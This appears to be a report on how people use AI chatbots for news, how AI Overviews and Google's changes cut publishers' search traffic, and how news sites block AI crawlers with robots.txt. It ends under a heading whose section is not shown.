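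In the same nine-country survey, 72% of people who used AI for news trusted the answers, compared with 44% of users in the *Digital News Report*. The two figures cover different countries and measure different things, since a person can be satisfied with last week's answers without trusting chatbots as a source of news in general.

*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots at least sometimes come across information they believe is inaccurate. In the same Pew Research Center survey, 29% of these users find it easy to tell what is true, 36% find it difficult and 34% are unsure, according to the AI newsletter Plainspoke (2026). These figures don't measure how accurate the chatbots' answers are.

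### Clicking through to publishers

Publishers worry that a chatbot's answer will satisfy people who would otherwise have visited a news site, so the Institute asked people in 27 markets how often they click through to the original story. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often do, compared with 4% of all respondents.

Press coverage has often used only one of these two figures. Press Gazette quoted the 42%, while Ground News' *Reuters Report Shows Slow Adoption of AI News Chatbots* (2026) carries a summary from The Decoder, an AI news site, that gives the 4%. That figure comes straight after the share of people who use chatbots for news, so readers could easily think that 96% of those users rarely click. Both figures are correct, because chatbot news users are 9% of respondents in the 27 markets, and 42% of 9% is about 4%.

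| Always or often click through to the original story | Share of users | Share of everyone | People who use it for news |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 42% | 4% | 9% |
| Search engines | 44% | 19% | about 43% |
| Social media | 36% | 17% | about 47% |

The last column gives the size of each audience. The chatbot figure comes from the Institute, and the other two are calculated by dividing the share of all respondents who regularly click through by the share of users who do. Far more people regularly click through from search and social media than from chatbots because search and social media have four or five times as many news users. If chatbots had as large an audience as search and kept their current click-through rate, about 18% of all respondents would regularly click through from them.

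That rate might fall as the audience grows. Chatbot users are unusually keen on news, and keen readers are more likely to want the full story wherever they find it. People who take up chatbots later may be less interested and click less. The Institute warns against directly comparing the rates for chatbots, search engines and social networks because their users differ in how interested they are in news. A fairer test would compare how often the same people click from each.

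The share of chatbot news users who regularly click through from chatbots ranges from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. Because South Korea also has a large chatbot news audience, 8% of all respondents there regularly click through, compared with 3% in Spain and 1% in the UK. For social media, the share of all respondents who do so ranges from 9% in the UK to 22% in Spain and 31% in Argentina.

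These survey responses are weak evidence of how much traffic publishers receive. One person may use "often" to mean clicking through from half of AI answers, while another may mean one in ten. People forget what they clicked, and some probably overstate it because reading the original sounds more responsible. Someone who asks one question a week and always clicks also sends publishers fewer visits than someone who asks a hundred and clicks on ten of the answers. The comparison with search is complicated by the AI answers that many search pages now include. Measured clicks are better evidence of traffic, though they cannot show why people click.

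Among people who click through, the most common reason is wanting more detail, given by 51% of chatbot users, 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. Chatbot users are more likely than the others to click to verify the story or learn more about its source. The differences are 9 percentage points or less, but they fit how chatbots work. A long answer leaves less detail to look for, and its reader may not know where the information came from.

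Some people use chatbots to check news stories, and some visit publishers' sites to verify what a chatbot told them. These verification visits could become more valuable to trusted news brands, but only if readers doubt chatbots' answers. If people became more confident in chatbots, publishers could lose visits even if the same number of people used chatbots.

### What other surveys find

Two newer surveys found growth in the use of AI for news in countries where the *Digital News Report* found little or none. In the six countries that the *Generative AI and News Report* has covered since 2024, the share of people who use AI for news rose from 3% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 9% in 2026. Overall weekly use of AI in the same countries rose from 18% to 34% and then 51%.

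The use of AI for news has grown at about the same rate as AI use overall. In each of the three years, about one-sixth of weekly AI users used it for news (3% of people out of 18%, 6% out of 34% and 9% out of 51%). These ratios are imprecise because the percentages are small, but there is no sign that AI users are becoming more likely to use it for news. The share of people who use AI to get information of any kind grew faster, from 11% to 38%.

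Pew's surveys show American use growing too. In August 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 2% of adults got news from chatbots often and 7% did so sometimes. Pew repeated the survey in August 2026:

| How often Americans get news from AI chatbots | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Often or sometimes | 9% | 15% |
| Rarely | 16% | about 20% |
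| Never | 75% | 65% |

Pew surveyed more than 5,000 randomly recruited people each time, so a 6pp rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. The *Digital News Report* found no growth in the United States, but it compared the first weeks of 2025 with the first weeks of 2026. Both results would be right if most of the growth came in the spring and summer of 2026. Many of the new users may also get news from chatbots only occasionally, so a question about the past week would often miss them.

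The share of Americans who use chatbots for news is 6% (in the past week), 15% (at least sometimes) or 35% (ever), depending on the question. In 2025, fewer than 1% of Americans preferred chatbots to other sources of news. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports that when Pew asked about breaking news, 2% of adults under 50 and less than 1% of older people chose chatbots. This is consistent with the Reuters Institute's finding that AI is the main source of news for 1% of people.

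Estimates vary even more in Britain. The Reuters Institute's figure is 4%, but according to the headline of Ponsford's article on Ofcom's 2026 survey, one in five Britons use AI for news. Ofcom's question covers a longer period and includes chance encounters with news, so it counts many people who would not say they had used a chatbot for news.

Surveys before the American midterm elections in November 2026 differed in a similar way. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8% of adults were using chatbots for this purpose. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 21% had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. The higher figure includes people who only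 planned to use AI, some of whom probably never did. "AI" is also a broader term than "chatbots", and some people may have counted AI answers in search results. The poll is therefore not evidence that as many as 21% used chatbots for election information.

The word "news" is also ambiguous. In the *Generative AI and News Report*, 24% of people had used AI to research a topic in the past week and 18% to answer factual questions. Someone who asks ChatGPT how a new tax will affect them may think of this as research, even though the answer relies on recent reporting. The share of people who learn about current events from AI is probably higher than the 9% who say they use it for news.

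### Counting AI answers in search results

Far more people see AI-written text in search results than open a chatbot for news. In the nine-country survey, 57% had seen or used AI answers from a search engine in the past week. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that 77% of US adults see AI summaries at least sometimes. The share who often see them rose from 45% in 2025 to 59% in 2026.

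These percentages cover searches on every subject, so they cannot replace the chatbot figures as a measure of news use. But 70% of Americans at least sometimes use search engines for news, and Reed (2026) reports in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News* that they often do so to verify a story or learn more about it. Since 77% of adults see AI summaries and 70% use search for news, at least 47% must do both. Some of them may never have seen a summary on a news search, because Google leaves AI Overviews off many searches about breaking stories.

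Publishers also show readers AI-written text. In the nine countries, 20% of people had seen a bullet-point AI summary of a news story in the past week, about twice the share who used AI for news in the six countries with earlier data. The true share could be higher, because readers do not always notice a label or remember it when surveyed.

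## Traffic records and what they show about visits to news sites

Traffic records do not depend on people's memories, so they can be used to check what survey respondents say about searching and clicking. They show that publishers are losing visits from Google much faster than people report giving up search as a way to find news.

### Ways of counting visits

Many publishers put code on their pages that counts each page view and records which link brought the reader. The analytics company Chartbeat combines these counts from thousands of client websites around the world, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). The counts are useful for tracking changes in a publisher's traffic, but they measure page views rather than people and cover only Chartbeat's clients. They are also incomplete on where readers came from, since visits through links in private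 messages often leave no record of their origin.

Other researchers recruit panels of people who let software record their browsing. A panel can capture searches that did not lead to a visit, which a publisher's counter does not record. But people who agree to be recorded may not be typical, and several of the panels below cover only desktop computers. Companies such as Similarweb and Semrush publish traffic estimates for individual sites.

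Publishers also report on their own traffic, but they choose what to disclose. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the British competition regulator that its click-through rates fell by as much as 89% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That figure is a worst case, and DMG Media was complaining to the same regulator about Google's use of its content. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Condé Nast's chief executive said search had fallen from a majority of the company's visits to 25%, yet its revenue rose in 2025.

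None of these methods measures how many people read or watch a publisher's work without leaving a platform. When someone watches a newspaper's video on TikTok, for example, the newspaper's website traffic does not include that view.

### Visits from Google search

The Reuters Institute's overview cites Chartbeat data showing that visits from Google search to over 2,500 sites fell by 33% worldwide and 38% in the United States between November 2024 and November 2025. More recent Chartbeat data show a steeper fall. The table also covers Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles and videos that Google shows on phones.

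| Chartbeat data | Google search | Google Discover |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to November 2025 | −33% | −21% |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | −34% | −15% |
| July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% | steeper fall than before |

The Discover figure in the first row comes from the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*, and the second row comes from Axios. For the third row, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) adds that the data cover hundreds of publishers and that the fall was twice as steep as in the previous year. The three periods overlap, so the falls cannot be added together.

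Starting from November 2024 exaggerates the first fall, because the American presidential election that month gave people unusual reason to search for news. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* that Google search visits had fallen by only 21% since May 2023. They must therefore have risen by about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024 (0.79 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.18), and nearly half of the later fall reversed that rise. July 2025 was a more ordinary month, so the 40% fall is better evidence of a lasting loss.

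Publishers are losing search traffic faster than they expected. The Institute surveyed 280 media leaders in 51 countries for its yearly forecast, and they predicted that traffic from search engines would fall by 43% over three years, or about 17% a year. Chartbeat's figures show that publishers lost almost as much in the year to July 2026 alone as the leaders predicted for all three years.

Small publishers have lost the most. Over two years, visits from search fell by 60% for sites with 1,000–10,000 page views a day, 47% for those with 10,000–100,000 and 22% for larger ones. Consistent with this pattern, premium publishers surveyed by their trade body, Digital Content Next, reported a median fall of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with the same weeks a year earlier (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*). But Business Insider, a large publisher, lost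 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21% of its staff, according to the UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*.

Total traffic has fallen much less than traffic from search. Average weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers dropped by 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios describes as normal for a year with fewer elections. But the decline in search traffic could account for the whole drop. In July 2025 search supplied 19% of traffic to Chartbeat's sites (Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat*), and losing a third of that would reduce the total by about 6%. The comparison is rough because the figures cover slightly different periods.

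By the third quarter of 2026, search supplied 12% of page views for North American publishers. *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026) points out that a smaller share does not prove that search sent fewer visits, because other traffic may have grown. Direct visits, clicks from one page of a site to another and visits from privately shared links did increase, according to *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026). But Chartbeat's counts show that the number of visits from search was also falling.

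The largest American news sites have lost more of their total traffic. Visits to the current top 50 fell by 37% between July 2024 and July 2026, and CNN's monthly visits from search fell by 61%, from 124.4 million to 48.4 million (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic*). Using Similarweb data, Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, report that American visits to top news sites fell by 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. The Similarweb figures are probably daily or per-site averages, since CNN alone gets more visits from search in a month.

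Both comparisons start from months with exceptional news. In July 2024, a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. Some of the traffic would have been lost even if Google had not changed its search pages.

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) uses Semrush data to show that both direct and search visits to news publishers fell after May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews. An AI answer on a search page does not stop anyone from typing in a newspaper's address, so the fall in direct visits fits better with the survey's finding that interest in news has declined.

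### Google Discover and Facebook

Reach, a British news publisher, told investors that its visits from Google Discover fell by 46% in the second half of 2025. Its chief executive, Piers North, said Google was giving priority to video and content made by users. Reach's loss was more than twice the average in Chartbeat's data, so it shows how exposed one publisher can be rather than what happened to most. The Reuters Institute found that overall use of Discover had increased, so a feed can gain users while sending fewer of them to a particular publisher.

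Meta decided in January 2025 to show more political content on Facebook to people who wanted it. In the first quarter of that year, Facebook posts by 50 big publishers got three times as many likes, comments and shares as a year earlier, according to a NewsWhip report cited in Maher's *Facebook Engagement Jumps for Media, But Monetization Is Elusive (for now)*. But the Boston Globe, Dow Jones and Ad Fontes Media told Maher's publication that their visits from Facebook had stayed level or fallen. Chartbeat's data on 3,800 sites showed a slight increase in page views from Facebook, too small to count as a trend (Digiday's *Some news publishers see resurgence of Facebook referral traffic*).

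Some coverage described a stronger recovery. An earlier article by Tobitt reported that Facebook's share of visits from social networks had risen at three-quarters of the world's biggest news sites in the year to March 2025. A larger share doesn't necessarily mean more visits, because total social traffic may be shrinking. Social Media Today noted that total visits from social networks rose at only 48% of the 68 sites. Facebook traffic was still far below its 2022 level.

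So the growth in Facebook news use that the survey recorded may have brought publishers few extra visits, possibly because people who come across news there read only the post. But these traffic figures cover only the first months after Meta's change, and visits may have increased by the March 2026 repoll.

### How AI Overviews affect clicks

The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 to measure what people did after seeing an AI Overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 18% of the participants' 68,879 searches produced an AI Overview. Participants clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on 1% of visits to pages with one.

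This comparison alone cannot show that AI Overviews reduce clicks, because Google shows them for some kinds of search more than others. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound might not have clicked on anything even without an overview. After Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and wording of each search and for individual habits, the odds of a click were still about half as high with an overview. They retrieved the results pages in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March.

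For the experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension that recorded their activity for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of participants either noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

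| Searches for which Google produced an AI Overview | Overview shown | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no click to an outside site | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search, overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |

In a randomised experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared. PPC Land reported that a revision in June 2026 put the effect at 39.8%. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that did not trigger an overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites a second randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues, that also found a reduction of about 40%.

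Google says its AI search tools create "new opportunities for content and businesses to be discovered" (Fortune, 2025). It has also argued that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that people who clicked stayed on the outside site just as long, and left it immediately just as often, whether or not they had seen AI Overviews. Links in the overviews supplied only about 8% of clicks. People did not search more when they saw overviews, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks.

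Some sites may still gain. Liu mentions research which found that AI Overviews increased activity in the Reddit communities they could cite. An experiment that averages over the whole web can miss such exceptions.

Since 31 August 2026, any website has been able to leave AI Overviews without losing its place in Google's ordinary results, but hardly any have done so. Liu found that more than 99.5% of 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers were still appearing in overviews a week later. This does not show that overviews benefit these sites, because a site that leaves loses the few clicks its citations bring, and Google can still show an overview above its link and cite a competitor instead.

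The experiment's participants came from a website that pays people to take part in research and used Chrome on desktop computers, so the effect on phones could be larger or smaller. The experiment also covered searches of every kind, not just news. The available estimate for news comes from *Surviving the clickpocalypse*, a study by Scrunch, which sells AI search tools. About 20% of news searches with an AI Overview led to a publisher's site, compared with 30% of those without one, but Scrunch attributes most of the gap to the kinds of search that get an overview. If that is right, the effect on news is well below 40%.

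Another trend appears to favour Google. Semrush found that among keywords with AI Overviews, the share of searches ending without a click fell from over 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October (AdExchanger). People may have started clicking more as they got used to the overviews. But Google was also adding overviews to more searches, and if people were already more likely to click in those searches, the share would have fallen without any change in behaviour.

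### How much of the lost traffic AI Overviews explain

The experiments measure the effect on searches that have an AI Overview. The effect on all clicks also depends on how common overviews are. Liu cites Similarweb's estimate that they appeared on 43% of American searches in mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier. If each overview reduces clicks by 40%, and these searches would otherwise bring as many clicks as any others, the level of clicks compared with a Google that had no overviews would be:

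2025: 1 − 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.94

2026: 1 − 0.43 × 0.40 ≈ 0.83

That is a fall of about 12% in a year, less than a third of the 40% fall in Chartbeat's data. The estimate is rough, since Chartbeat's publishers are not all American and may attract more of the searches that get overviews. Even so, AI Overviews are unlikely to explain most of the loss. Changes to Google's rankings, its separate AI Mode, the use of chatbots and weaker demand for news could all have contributed, and the traffic records do not separate their effects.

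### Why the survey shows little change in search

In the 2026 survey, the share of people who mainly reach online news through search was unchanged among older people and fell by only 3 percentage points among those under 35. This is compatible with a large fall in visits, because the survey records people's main route to news, while Chartbeat counts visits to sites. Someone who searches for news ten times a week but now clicks on four results instead of six would still name search as their main route, even though sites get a third fewer visits from them.

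This happened in Agarwal and Sen's study, where participants made about as many searches with AI Overviews as without them but clicked less.

The two measures also cover different material. Chartbeat's clients include sites that offer health advice or gardening tips, and even a newspaper may get many of its search visits from recipes or television listings. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending American searches through Google in March and April 2026, and found that the share with an AI Overview varied widely by subject:

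| Trending searches | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|
| Hobbies and leisure | 46.1% |
| Science | 39.9% |
| Health | 26.6% |
| Law and government | 9.6% |
| Politics | 7.5% |
| All subjects | 13.7% |

If overviews reduce clicks by 40% when they appear, sites would lose about 18% of their clicks from searches on hobbies (0.461 × 0.40), but only 3% from searches on politics. Someone who mainly searches for hard news might notice almost no difference. The contrast is weaker for people who ask full questions, because 64.7% of trending searches phrased as questions produced an overview.

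Publisher size may also help explain why traffic records and survey answers differ. The small sites that lost the most traffic account for little of most people's news reading, so their losses can lower the average across publishers without changing many survey answers.

### Visits from chatbots

Chatbots send publishers very few visits. In Chartbeat's data, page views from ChatGPT more than tripled between December 2024 and December 2025, but all chatbots together still accounted for less than 1% of the page views publishers received from other services. At the 50 largest American news sites, generative AI accounted for 0.4% of visits in 2026.

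Chatbots compare more favourably with search in the survey than in traffic records. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often click through, almost the same as for search (44%). Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found a large difference between chatbots and search in American households' desktop browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025.

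| Recorded use, October 2024 to July 2025 | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of use | One session | One search |
| Followed by a visit to an outside site | 5.4% | 31.1% |
| Households with no such visit in ten months | 74.4% | 9.6% |

The gap is probably even wider per question, since a ChatGPT session can contain several questions. It also persisted when Shi and colleagues compared the same household's use of both services. ChatGPT's rate rose during the study from about 2.6% to a peak of 6.7%, but stayed far below Google's.

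The traffic records and the survey results could both be right, so the records do not prove that respondents exaggerate. Most ChatGPT sessions have nothing to do with news, and someone who wants help with a letter has no reason to visit another site. About one-sixth of weekly AI users get news from AI. If 42% of that group often click through, those who do are only about 7% of all weekly users. By comparison, 26% of the households in the study had at least one recorded visit.

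ChatGPT's referrals are also less useful to many publishers than Google's. The share going to sites that rely on advertising was 27.5 percentage points smaller than the share of Google's referrals, while reference, academic and technical sites received larger shares.

Publishers could lose more visits if people use chatbots instead of ordinary searches. Shi and colleagues found that households searched more when they began using ChatGPT regularly, but that after 20–30 weeks their searches had fallen by about 39% of the earlier average. ChatGPT may not have caused these changes, because the households chose when to start, perhaps as their needs changed. A better test came in February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo did not detectably change overall, although they fell among households that had searched less to begin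 with.

Referral counts may understate how many visits chatbots bring to news sites. Someone can read about a story in ChatGPT and later open a newspaper's app, and that visit won't be recorded as coming from the chatbot. Scrunch found that people who discussed news with an AI assistant were 20.5 percentage points more likely to visit a news site in the following week than people who discussed something else. But people who ask about the news are probably interested in it that week anyway, and that interest, rather than the chatbot, may explain most of the difference.

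### Checking survey answers against records

None of the studies above asked people what news they read last week and compared the answers with records of the same people's browsing, so they can't show how far people misstate their news use. Pew recorded what people clicked, as did Agarwal and Sen, while the *Digital News Report* asked different people what they remembered. A gap between the clicks and the answers could come from faulty memory or from differences in the people, countries and kinds of search involved.

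Trends are easier to compare. The share of survey respondents who use publishers' websites and apps fell from 53% in 2025 to 51% in 2026, a relative drop of about 4%. Page views measured by Chartbeat fell by a similar 6%, which supports the survey's finding that people are using publishers' own sites less. The similarity is partly coincidence, because the survey measures readers and Chartbeat measures page views. The number of readers falls faster than page views if occasional readers leave first, but it doesn't fall at all if everyone stays and reads less.

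Publishers' traffic records cannot show whether platforms have overtaken television and news websites. A fall in visits to news sites could mean that people now get the same news on Instagram, or that they get less news altogether. Platform logs of who saw which news posts, and for how long, would help to distinguish these explanations, but they belong to companies such as Meta and Google.

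## Audits of which AI crawlers news sites allow

Articles published in the same month as the *Digital News Report 2026*, but independently of it, reported that more news sites were blocking AI crawlers by default. Crawlers are programs that fetch web pages automatically. Search Engine Journal's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* came out on 10 June 2026, six days before the Reuters Institute's report, and drew on interviews with executives in Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. The *Digital News Report* surveys audiences, and neither its overview nor its chapter on chatbots measures how many sites block crawlers.

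The names make the two stories easy to confuse, but the Reuters that blocks crawlers is the news agency, not the Reuters Institute.

The June articles named Reuters, Time, People Inc. and The Atlantic as publishers that had switched to default blocking. These four examples show that the practice was spreading among large publishers, but measuring how common it is requires checking many sites.

### How crawlers and robots.txt work

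AI companies use crawlers for several purposes and often give each crawler its own name, so a website can allow one and block another. The examples below come from Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which tracks crawlers on thousands of websites.

| Purpose | Examples | Likely effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI models | GPTBot (OpenAI), ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Future models learn less from the site |
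| Building a search index | OAI-SearchBot, Claude-SearchBot | Chatbots are less likely to find and link to the site |
| Fetching a page for a live answer | ChatGPT-User, Claude-User | A chatbot cannot read the page when someone asks about it |

Google is harder to block because its AI Overviews use the same index as its ordinary search results. A publisher that blocked Google's main crawler would risk disappearing from search altogether. Publishers can avoid that risk by using Google's separate opt-out from AI Overviews.

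A website lists its rules for crawlers in robots.txt, a public text file at a standard address on the site. The format dates from 1994. A publisher that wants to keep out particular crawlers names them:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI companies use. The slash covers the whole site. Any crawler that the file doesn't list may still access the site.

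A publisher that blocks by default names the crawlers it approves and refuses the rest:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

The asterisk stands for any crawler without a rule of its own, so the first file would allow a new AI company's crawler and the second would block it.

Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, says that compliance with robots.txt is voluntary and that some crawlers ignore it, including most of those that fetch pages at a user's request.

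Technical blocking does not depend on the crawler's cooperation. The publisher's server, or a network company working for the publisher, checks each request and sends blocked crawlers an error message instead of the page. The check may use the name the crawler gives, its internet address or a digital signature.

In *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao tested for technical blocking by requesting pages under the names of AI crawlers. About 17% of the reputable news sites they studied refused requests under both Anthropic crawler names tested. Just over half of those sites, or roughly 9% of all the reputable sites, had no matching rule in robots.txt, so an audit of robots.txt files alone would have missed them.

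### What the audits found

Publishers began naming AI crawlers in their robots.txt files soon after OpenAI published instructions for blocking its own in August 2023. For the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers*, Richard Fletcher examined archived robots.txt files from the 15 most used online news sources in each of ten countries. At the end of 2023, 48% of the sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers and 24% blocked Google's AI crawler. The share blocking OpenAI ranged from 79% in the United States to 20% in Mexico and Poland. Newspapers and magazines were more likely to block OpenAI (57%) than broadcasters (48%) or outlets that began online (31%).

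A few of the Mexican and Polish sites blocked Google's AI crawler only because they had long blocked all crawlers. Blocking crawlers by default is therefore older than generative AI, but large publishers have only recently started doing it in response to AI companies.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues followed a larger group of sites, which the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check had judged reliable. The share refusing at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. BuzzStream, which sells software for digital public relations, later examined leading news sites. Its *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* found that 79% refused at least one training crawler and 71% refused at least one crawler that retrieves pages for AI answers.

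Known Agents' *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard* checks the robots.txt files of 1,000 leading publishers every day. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) used this audit to report that about 2% of the English-language publishers it covers refused all bots by default in November 2026. This amounts to about 20 sites, many of which belong to News Corp.

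| Sites checked | Date | What the sites refused | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 leading news sources in each of ten countries | End of 2023 | OpenAI's crawlers | 48% |
| 3,179 reputable news sites with a valid file | 2025 | At least one of 63 AI crawlers | 60% |
| Top news sites (BuzzStream) | 2025 | At least one AI training crawler | 79% |
| Top news sites (BuzzStream) | 2025 | All the AI crawlers checked | 14% |
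| 1,000 leading English-language publishers | November 2026 | Every crawler not on an approved list | About 2% |

These results are compatible because the audits counted different things. Most leading news sites block some AI crawlers, but very few block crawlers by default. A newspaper that blocks only GPTBot counts toward the 79% but not the 2%. A site that blocks every AI crawler on an auditor's list counts toward the 14%, but it isn't in the 2% if it still admits crawlers that aren't on the list.

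Even long lists of unwanted crawlers leave many out. Known Agents puts average coverage at 21% of the AI scrapers it knows about. The reputable sites in the 2025 study refused an average of 15.5 of the 63 AI crawlers, or about a quarter.

Counting the names on these lists understates how much crawling they cover, because a few crawlers account for most of the activity. In Known Agents' index, seven crawlers account for about 74% of recorded crawling for AI training. A publisher that named those seven would cover most of that activity but only a tiny fraction of the 2,000 or more AI-related bots the company tracks. Known Agents sells tools for controlling bots, so it has an interest in showing that publishers' rules are incomplete.

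News publishers are more likely than other sites to block AI crawlers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, by Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman, found that about 75% of 30 large newspaper sites had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, while fewer than 10% of top retailers blocked AI crawlers. *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, by Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, found that nearly four in ten of the world's top sites of all kinds were closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt.

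The 2% figure probably understates default blocking because it leaves out publishers that block only on their servers. There is no published figure from earlier years to compare it with, so the evidence that default blocking is growing comes from individual publishers.

### Publishers that block by default

The Atlantic switched to an approved list of AI crawlers in late 2025. It allows crawlers covered by a licensing deal, such as OpenAI's, and others only if they send enough readers. Digiday's *Inside The Atlantic’s AI bot blocking strategy* describes a scorecard the magazine uses to compare them. One crawler it blocked had tried to revisit the site 564,000 times in seven days, almost once a second.

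People Inc., a large American magazine publisher, followed at the start of 2026 and enforces its list technically. The change increased the number of crawler names it blocks from about 2,100 to more than 30,000. It also broke the company's email syndication, because People Inc. had forgotten to approve the partner systems that automatically check that links work before publishing. The company fixed the problem in about five minutes.

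Reuters and Time decided in May 2026 to admit only bots they had approved. Time admits about 70, including some from large AI companies and social networks and some that keep its own website running. Reuters approves a bot if its operator pays for content, or if the bot sends visitors, helps the site function or supports advertising. Its list includes bots from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and OpenAI. Reuters had first monitored bots for two years to work out which ones it could refuse without losing revenue.

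Dow Jones switched in the same month, although this became public only in November. Its new rules apply to every news site it runs for consumers, whether or not readers pay, so they cover MarketWatch and Barron's as well as The Wall Street Journal. The Journal approves more than 60 bots, including three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with News Corp, the owner of Dow Jones.

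News UK, another News Corp company, replaced its list of blocked AI crawlers with a list of approved ones, but its chief technology officer, Tom Jackson, still considers the system not "nuanced and sophisticated" enough (Tobitt (2026), in *Fifth of News UK website traffic was 'non-human' in past six months*). Digiday's *Le Monde blocked the bots* reports in its headline that some of Le Monde's paying readers now arrive through AI agents, so a rule against all unapproved bots could block agents acting for subscribers.

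### How much traffic is automated

Known Agents attributed 34% of page views to bots over 90 days ending in November 2026. AI-related bots made up 29% of those bot views, or about 10% of all page views (0.34 × 0.29).

The figure covers more than 5,000 websites of all kinds, so it is not an estimate for news sites. Deck calls the sites randomly selected, but Known Agents describes them as sites that use its tracking tools. Owners worried about bots have more reason to install such tools, which could make the figure too high. But the index counts only bots it can recognise, so any bot that passes for a human reader lowers the apparent share.

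Other estimates of bots' share of traffic range from about a fifth to about half. Known Agents' *2025 Year In Review* put it at about 40%, and the network company Fastly found 49%. At News UK, about a fifth of traffic over six months was non-human. The company blocked roughly a third of that, or 6% of all its traffic, as malicious. Jackson said that bot attacks had been more frequent before News UK installed new protection, so its current share of bot traffic may be lower than at less protected sites.

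These estimates cover different websites and use different measures, so differences between them are poor evidence of a trend. Repeated measurements by one company are better evidence. Digiday reported that DataDome, a security firm, found that AI companies' crawlers grew from 2.6% of verified bot traffic among its customers in January 2025 to 10.1% in August.

### Reasons to block crawlers

Many publishers hope that blocking will persuade AI companies to pay. Nolly Evans, chief development officer at Dow Jones, says the new rules signal that others "must negotiate and partner directly with us". FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* treats a robots.txt file as a public, dated record of a publisher's position, which could serve as evidence in licensing talks or regulatory cases. Trusted Media Brands, an American publisher, expects its barriers and published prices to strengthen any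 future legal claim (Digiday).

It is unclear how much bargaining power default blocking adds. Reuters has licensing agreements with Microsoft and Meta, and Alphonse Hardel, who leads its licensing business, says earlier blocking helped persuade companies to negotiate. But Reuters signed deals before it adopted default blocking, and AI companies may have wanted its valuable newswire whatever its robots.txt file contained.

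The saving on server costs is easier to measure. Hardel says the savings from reduced bot traffic "almost" cover the fee of the company that manages the blocking. A smaller site with fewer bots might save less than such a service costs, but editing robots.txt is free.

Publishers also see little reason to give content to AI services that keep readers away from their sites. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs search strategy at the Telegraph, told BuzzStream that there is "almost no value exchange". Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, found that Anthropic crawled about 2,500 pages on news sites for every visit it sent back, compared with 152 for OpenAI and 33 for Perplexity.

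Those ratios show how one-sided the exchange is overall, but they are less useful for deciding which crawlers to refuse. Much of the crawling is to gather training data and was never likely to produce visits. A publisher could reduce crawling without losing many visits by refusing training crawlers and allowing those that build a search index.

### Reasons to admit them

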